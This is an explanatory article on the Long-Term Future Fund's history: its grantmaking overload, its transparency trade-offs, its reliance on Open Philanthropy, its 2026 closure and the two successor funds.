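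Sanjay, from the charity-research group SoGive, described a system the group had already tried. Junior people sat in on calls with applicants, wrote notes and gave their opinions. More experienced people reviewed the applications and spoke to the applicants, and the most senior experts advised at key moments. SoGive managed to give feedback to every applicant, which the LTFF rarely did. Sanjay said that when junior staff were inclined to reject an application, senior people rarely wanted to revive it. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the juniors were right, because a senior person who has only a junior colleague's notes may not notice what that colleague missed.

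Parikh replied that SoGive's programme had only 26 applicants and gave away about $300,000, while the LTFF had received around 1,000 applications the year before. He guessed that the method would not scale well. If the LTFF's staff stayed the same size, a single hour-long call with two people on it would have used two of the roughly three hours available for each application, which supports his guess. But Sanjay's point was that the extra hours could come from junior people who were cheaper and keen to learn. Parikh said EA Funds had tried junior managers with mixed success, but that assistant managers at the Infrastructure Fund had generally worked out well.

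A reader of *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) similarly asked whether someone with general knowledge of effective altruism but little grantmaking experience could take over some of the tasks. Splitting the work this way avoids much of the dispute, because checking a budget or chasing a reference does not require expert judgement about AI research. EA Funds eventually moved towards Kagan's position. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) announced a full-time team for the LTFF's successor, although in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* Parikh still defended relying on part-time experts.

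### Fewer explanations for donors

The overload also reduced what the fund published. Its payout reports had included long explanations of individual grants, but in 2021 they were already late. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described their *July 2021* report as "substantially delayed". The *Long-Term Future Fund* report for December 2021 did not appear until August 2022.

Bergal then stopped requiring detailed reports because she felt the managers were overwhelmed with applications. In October 2022, EA Funds launched an online list of grants, with each grant's recipient, amount and project summary. In *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database*, Parikh (2022) called the old reports excellent but said he would rather managers spent their limited time evaluating grants. He suggested they might highlight a few grants each month instead.

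Bergal had hoped that managers would publish explanations on their own. Zhang wrote a post about lessons from grantmaking, but Bergal says it now seems obvious that managers would not publish much without her active encouragement. The next payout report came out in the summer of 2023 and covered 16 months of grants. Until then, donors could look up what a grant was for but usually not why the managers had chosen it.

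### Grants the public could not see

A separate change let grantees keep their grants out of the public reports. Bergal now discusses the two changes together, but in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, Bergal and Vollmer (2021) mainly wanted to reach people who were put off by publicity, rather than to save time. Several people had told the funds they were not applying for this reason. Some worried about future employers, and others might need money for mental health support and not want that widely known. Opting out would very rarely hurt the chances of an individual or a new organisation, but might slightly reduce those of an established one.

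Only two of the 34 grantees in the December 2021 report opted out of public reporting. Over the next 16 months, 52 did, and they received $1.41 million, or 11 percent of the money the fund recommended. Their grants averaged about $27,000, less than the fund's overall average, which is consistent with most going to individuals. In the comments on the April 2023 *Long-Term Future Fund* report, a manager said that only a small minority of privacy requests were meant to protect dangerous information. The manager did not want to use that as an excuse for anonymous grants if donors broadly objected to them.

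Some donors objected, and one proposed that the fund publish the type of grant and the total spent on it, without names, so that people who disagreed with paying for mental health support could give elsewhere. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even that. The fund later published more anonymised grants. According to the *Long-Term Future Fund* report for May 2023 to March 2024, 25 grantees chose anonymity and received $790,251, while another 13 had no public report at all and received $529,819. Together they received about a fifth of the $6.29 million that Zhang and colleagues reported as the total recommended.

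In April 2022, Parikh tried to reassure donors that their money would not pay for projects they could not see, because EA Funds referred private grants to private funders. That is hard to reconcile with the April 2023 report, which lists 52 unreported grantees but only two referrals to other funders, unless private donors covered the rest in a way the managers did not count as a referral. Parikh also said that EA Funds was mostly for donors happy to rely on its managers' judgement. Another commenter pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending such funds to "most people", who had no way to assess the managers.

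Bergal presents both changes as a choice between contributing to the "epistemic commons", the community's shared knowledge, and making more good grants. She had always cared more about making good grants and still thought she had made the right trade, though she regretted that there had been so few reports. Letting grantees opt out is easier to defend, because it may have brought in people who would not otherwise have applied. Dropping the reports saved time, but she does not say how much, and the fund remained slow.

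Larks, a forum user, replied that Bergal had left out a third purpose, raising money. When Open Philanthropy keeps a grant private, its funders can still find out about it. The LTFF raised money from the public, so an anonymous grant hid the information from its own donors. Bergal partly anticipated this when she predicted that the fund would publish more reports as it did more of its own fundraising.

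Parikh was less critical of the fund's record than Bergal was. He agreed that it was less transparent than he wanted, but thought it looked pretty good compared with the grantmakers Open Philanthropy, Longview and Effective Giving. He conceded that those grantmakers might not need to be as open, because they raised less money from the public. This greatly weakens the comparison, since Larks's objection was that a fund owes more openness to public donors.

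One of the managers offered to let people restrict their donations to public grants. A commenter answered that this would change nothing unless almost everyone did it, because the fund could use the unrestricted money for the anonymous grants. The manager thought it would matter sooner. If a tenth of grants were anonymous and donors restricted 80 percent of the money, half of the remaining 20 percent would go to anonymous recipients, and fewer people might want to give without restrictions.

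## How did the fund depend on other funders, and what happened after Bergal left?

By the second half of 2021, the LTFF had found more projects it wanted to fund than its individual donors could pay for, so it applied to larger funders. According to Bergal's *Long-Term Future Fund* report for December 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $2,583,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest funder is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $1,417,000. Together that was about three times what the LTFF had given away in 2020. Bergal guessed that small donations would no longer be enough and that the fund would rely mainly on larger funders from then on.

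Open Philanthropy provided 40 percent of the LTFF's 2022 funding and 84 percent of the EA Infrastructure Fund's, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). (These are the forum usernames of Zhang and Parikh.) Open Philanthropy also covered EA Funds' running costs, about $700,000 a year across all four funds. It lists two grants for this purpose, totaling $602,000, mainly for the salaries of staff who handled operations and grant logistics.

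The two organisations also shared people. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming chair of the LTFF. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, which housed EA Funds, and met Parikh regularly to advise him.

In *EA Funds organisational update*, Parikh pointed out that most of the LTFF's money had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy, that Open Philanthropy's grants came with few restrictions, and that Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of what the fund did. But he also described several conversations with fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he, or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker assessing EA Funds, thought necessary. Fund managers who know where their money comes from can be influenced by a funder even if it attaches no conditions.

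### Beckstead and the overlap with Open Philanthropy

Like Bergal after him, Nick Beckstead ran the fund while working at Open Philanthropy. He managed it alone until 2018, along with a second fund for the effective altruism community. The two funds were meant for grants he wanted to make but couldn't make through his employer.

There turned out to be fewer of these than Beckstead expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own spending in these areas grew quickly. He explained this in a statement in *EA Funds* (2018), a post from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran the funds at the time. The main thing he had wanted to do at Open Philanthropy but couldn't was enlarge its existing grants, so he largely used the funds for that. He could have searched for other projects, but thought his time was better spent on his main job. He recommended handing the funds to people who could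 not make most of their grants by other means. CEA had also begun to worry that choosing managers only from Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell narrowed the range of views behind funding decisions.

Bergal became chair before she joined Open Philanthropy, so the fund drifted back into this arrangement. But unlike Beckstead, she had a large pool of applicants. In the September 2023 Q&A run by Linch and colleagues, she estimated that only about 10 percent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to one of Open Philanthropy's programmes.

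This suggests that the fund's open application form brought in projects Open Philanthropy did not see. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy would have rejected the other 90 percent. Bergal said Open Philanthropy had no open application for research on AI safety itself, and only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. She therefore warned against assuming a project was poor value because Open Philanthropy had not funded it.

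Parikh said that sharing a chair had helped less than one might think. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every good application the LTFF could not afford. But the fund did have some influence on Open Philanthropy. Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that her experience at the fund had led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to make grants faster and investigate certain areas sooner.

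### The separation of August 2023

The FTX Future Fund's closure left Open Philanthropy even more dominant among longtermist funders. Open Philanthropy staff approached Parikh in 2023 with proposals to make EA Funds more independent, and he announced the result in August. He hoped that small projects would depend less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds could also support work that Open Philanthropy found less promising, and a mistake by one organisation would do less harm to the other.

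Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund and also worked at Open Philanthropy, stepped down that month, and Bergal planned to follow in October. Parikh would stop meeting Zabel and talk to a different board member. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a six-month match of $2 for every $1 the public donated, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds.

Before the match, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less, so the donor might in effect be funding some other Open Philanthropy project. With the match, each dollar brought in two more. Zabel wrote that the matching money would probably otherwise have gone to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, so donors were redirecting it rather than adding to the total.

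A forum user, MichaelStJules, suggested a less flattering reason for the change. Open Philanthropy might have decided that the LTFF no longer met its standard for longtermist grants, and offered the match as a parting gift. It had recently raised that standard so far that about half of its past longtermist grants would have failed. Parikh took the offer of a match as some evidence that Open Philanthropy rated the LTFF above its other uses for the money. Zabel's statement is consistent with both views. She said the funds had often supported valuable projects that her organisation had not come across, but that people shouldn't necessarily take the match as a strong endorsement, especially of the funds' future work.

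The fund's independence from Open Philanthropy was limited from the start. EA Funds did not rule out having Open Philanthropy employees as ordinary fund managers. Zhang and Parikh did not expect the LTFF's outlook to change much, though they thought the fund would be a bit less likely to repeat Open Philanthropy's mistakes.

### The shortfall and the match

Parikh estimated that the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on projects above its funding bar, which it had already raised once to save money. Donations were far below that, even with the match.

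| | Per month | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Spending target | $1,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Expected public donations | $120,000 | $720,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's match | $240,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Shortfall | $640,000 | $3,840,000 |

He calculated that another $213,000 a month from the public would close the gap, because the match would triple it. But that would have brought public donations to about $2 million over six months, and only the first $1.75 million would be matched, because the match was capped at $3.5 million. Later in August, Linch and calebp accounted for the cap, added $200,000 for running costs, and asked the public for about $2 million on top of the donations they already expected.

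By 13 September, the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang no longer considered it very short of money, though it could still spend only about $550,000 a month. On 21 December, EA Funds announced that donors had used up the LTFF's match. They must have given at least $1.75 million, more than twice what Parikh had expected over the full six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match.

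The appeal showed that the LTFF could raise money from the public when it tried, but it did not make the fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy in the short term. Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the matched money, compared with 40 percent of the fund's money in 2022.

Some donors disliked the connection. One wrote under Parikh's announcement that the two funds had long seemed like a "slush fund" that Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures used to give money to their friends. The donor later added that this might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF. In reply, the fund pointed to its new payout report and said that relatively few grants depended on longtermist philosophy, although many were probably worthwhile only if there was a real chance of an AI or biological catastrophe in the next 20 to 100 years.

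The donor, who had some experience with airborne disease, appreciated the report but thought effective altruists sought advice from one another when they should have consulted the leading experts. The fund asked for examples of pandemic grants it should or should not have made. The donor offered to discuss the matter privately but did not want to argue about particular grants in public. The accusation of favouritism therefore had no specific case to support it, but the fund had mostly defended its subject matter rather than how it chose people. Kagan, the former manager, had criticised the fund's reliance on personal networks in much milder terms.

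### The search for a chair

In October 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a full-time chair at $120,000 to $240,000 a year, starting with a three-month trial. Zhang thought a good chair might be worth $500,000 to $5 million a year to the fund through better decisions and new donors. The fund extended the deadline to 17 November, and four days later it said it had assessed the first batch of applicants but had not finished hiring.

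The fund does not appear to have hired anyone. A couple of years later, a reader asked under the advertisement whether it had decided against hiring, and received no reply. In 2025, EA Funds still had only two full-time employees, and by 2026 Parikh was leading the LTFF himself. Bergal had suggested fixed application rounds as a fallback, but the fund kept accepting applications all year.

Bergal had also hoped that other funders would take over part of the fund's work. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) counted five new grantmaking bodies that year. Four of them planned to give a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million, though some of that came from existing donors and none of the five had much of a track record. The FTX collapse had removed several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding, so the new funders replaced only a small part of it.

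### Zhang's case for the fund

In December 2024, Zhang argued in a post for the Long-Term Future Fund that no other funder filled all of its roles. The fund supported researchers outside the big AI companies, helped people change careers, and paid for unusual projects quickly. Open Philanthropy still mostly made large AI safety grants. Schmidt Futures had a new programme on the science of AI safety, but it excluded catastrophic risks. On Manifund, anyone could post a project, but no funder was obliged to look at it. Zhang also thought AI companies had too much influence over the discussion of AI risk, partly because researchers who hope to work for a company may be reluctant to criticise it.

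Zhang estimated that the fund needed well over $1 million a year. At about $100,000 per person, $1 million pays for ten people for a year. That would support both roughly five to ten newcomers in training and two to five established researchers working independently full-time. In August 2023, the fund had wanted $1 million a month.

Zhang acknowledged that this is an argument for somebody doing these jobs and doesn't show that the LTFF did them well. Other organisations were already taking on some of them, especially training. But Zhang had seen several would-be replacements come and go. In January 2022, people had talked seriously about closing the fund, and almost three years later many of the projects meant to replace it did not exist. One commenter wondered whether the LTFF should leave early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and focus on work that Open Philanthropy would not fund.

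### The 2025 merger

Effective Ventures was winding down, so EA Funds needed a new home. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Parikh and two CEA leaders set a target date of 1 July 2025 for the merger. EA Funds moved more than $10 million a year across several legal systems with two full-time employees, and the three doubted that it would do as well alone. CEA could provide lawyers, accountants and fundraisers. During the move, anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until at least August for EA Funds to process their request.

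The authors admitted that the merger would concentrate decisions in fewer hands, and that grantmakers inside CEA might favour CEA's interests. The 2023 separation had ended Open Philanthropy's funding for EA Funds' grants, but Open Philanthropy still paid for EA Funds' operations and expected to continue doing so through CEA.

The authors also promised to consider renaming any fund whose staff or methods changed significantly, and thought this was most likely to happen to the LTFF.

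### Why the managers closed the fund

In August 2026, the managers announced they were closing the LTFF. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. Judging by the grants its managers recommended, the fund gave out more than half of that money between January 2022 and March 2024.

Parikh gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, noting that his colleagues might not share all of them. Other grantmakers now ran large programmes for technical AI safety, career changes and policy. AI company employees had billions of dollars to give away, and new funders were asking the LTFF's managers for advice.

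Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* provides some evidence of this growth, having supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, to September 2025. The LTFF, however, had specialised in individuals and very small projects. When EA Funds launched a successor on the same day, it argued that many institutional funders still did not make grants as small as $25,000.

Parikh thought that noticing important ideas other people underrated mattered more for spending the new money well than having enough hours to read applications. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to notice such ideas because they spent little time on research or running organisations. The LTFF had relied on people who did such work for most of the week, but Bergal had blamed part-time work for much of the fund's slowness. Both can be right, since part-time grantmakers may know a field well and still respond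 slowly.

The managers also had other things to do. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform that connects donors with people who assess projects for them.

Another problem was that Parikh's favourite grants often went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, which created the most legal risk for CEA. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to fit what CEA could handle. He called this a reasonable choice for CEA but not one he wanted to make himself. The merger had given the fund more administrative support but had not solved this problem.

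The managers set aside $0.9 million of the remaining money as a first grant to EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund. They set aside roughly $2.8 million more for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, so Habryka was helping to direct LTFF money through a platform he had founded. Lightcone waived its usual fees, which would have been about $100,000 on a $2 million contribution. A commenter welcomed this but thought the greater risk was that people in such a small field would favour friends and former colleagues.

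### Two successors and Bergal's remedies

The successors took up different parts of Bergal's list of possible fixes.

| Bergal's suggestion | Transformative AI Fund | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time chair | Yes, Lowe Lundin | No single chair |
| More evaluators | One full-time hire planned at launch | A growing group, paid 2 percent of what they direct |
| Fixed rounds | No, applications are always open | Yes, about every three months |
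| Independent regrantors | No | Yes, alongside the rounds |

The Transformative AI Fund is closer to the LTFF. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page describes grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals, new organisations and new projects. The fund has a narrower remit, though, and supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. It also plans to include private grants in its published totals, which would partly address the concerns of donors who had objected to anonymous spending.

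Lightcone Commons works very differently. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, as Oliver Habryka explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Donors can also rank projects, or rank the evaluators they trust. When two donors want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $3 million would give a project up to $100,000, and another with $1 million would give it up to $150,000. The first donor pays $75,000 of the initial $100,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

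Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, which removes much of the drudgery that made LTFF managers hard to recruit. Bergal had worried that independent regrantors would overlook good projects submitted through the application form. Lightcone's staff read and rate every application to reduce that risk, but no evaluator has to follow up on any given application.

A commenter calculated that applicants could wait two to five months for a decision, longer than most had waited at the LTFF. Habryka expected an average wait of about two months after the first round, and hoped to cut this to two or three weeks by holding monthly rounds from early 2027. Donors can also give regrantors a budget for urgent projects. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round funds it, the first $10,000 goes back into the regrantor's budget.

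Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His provisional list of donors included Dustin Moskovitz, who would give about $5 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long managed Moskovitz's giving. Recommendations were due by 23 October 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

The Transformative AI Fund has also published little. Giving What We Can has not evaluated it and does not extend its favourable 2023 view of the LTFF to the new team. At launch, EA Funds called fast, reliable replies a top priority but declined to promise a response time until it could meet one. It asked people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports and said the first would appear before the end of 2026. By early December there was no sign of that report or any figures on how long applicants were waiting.
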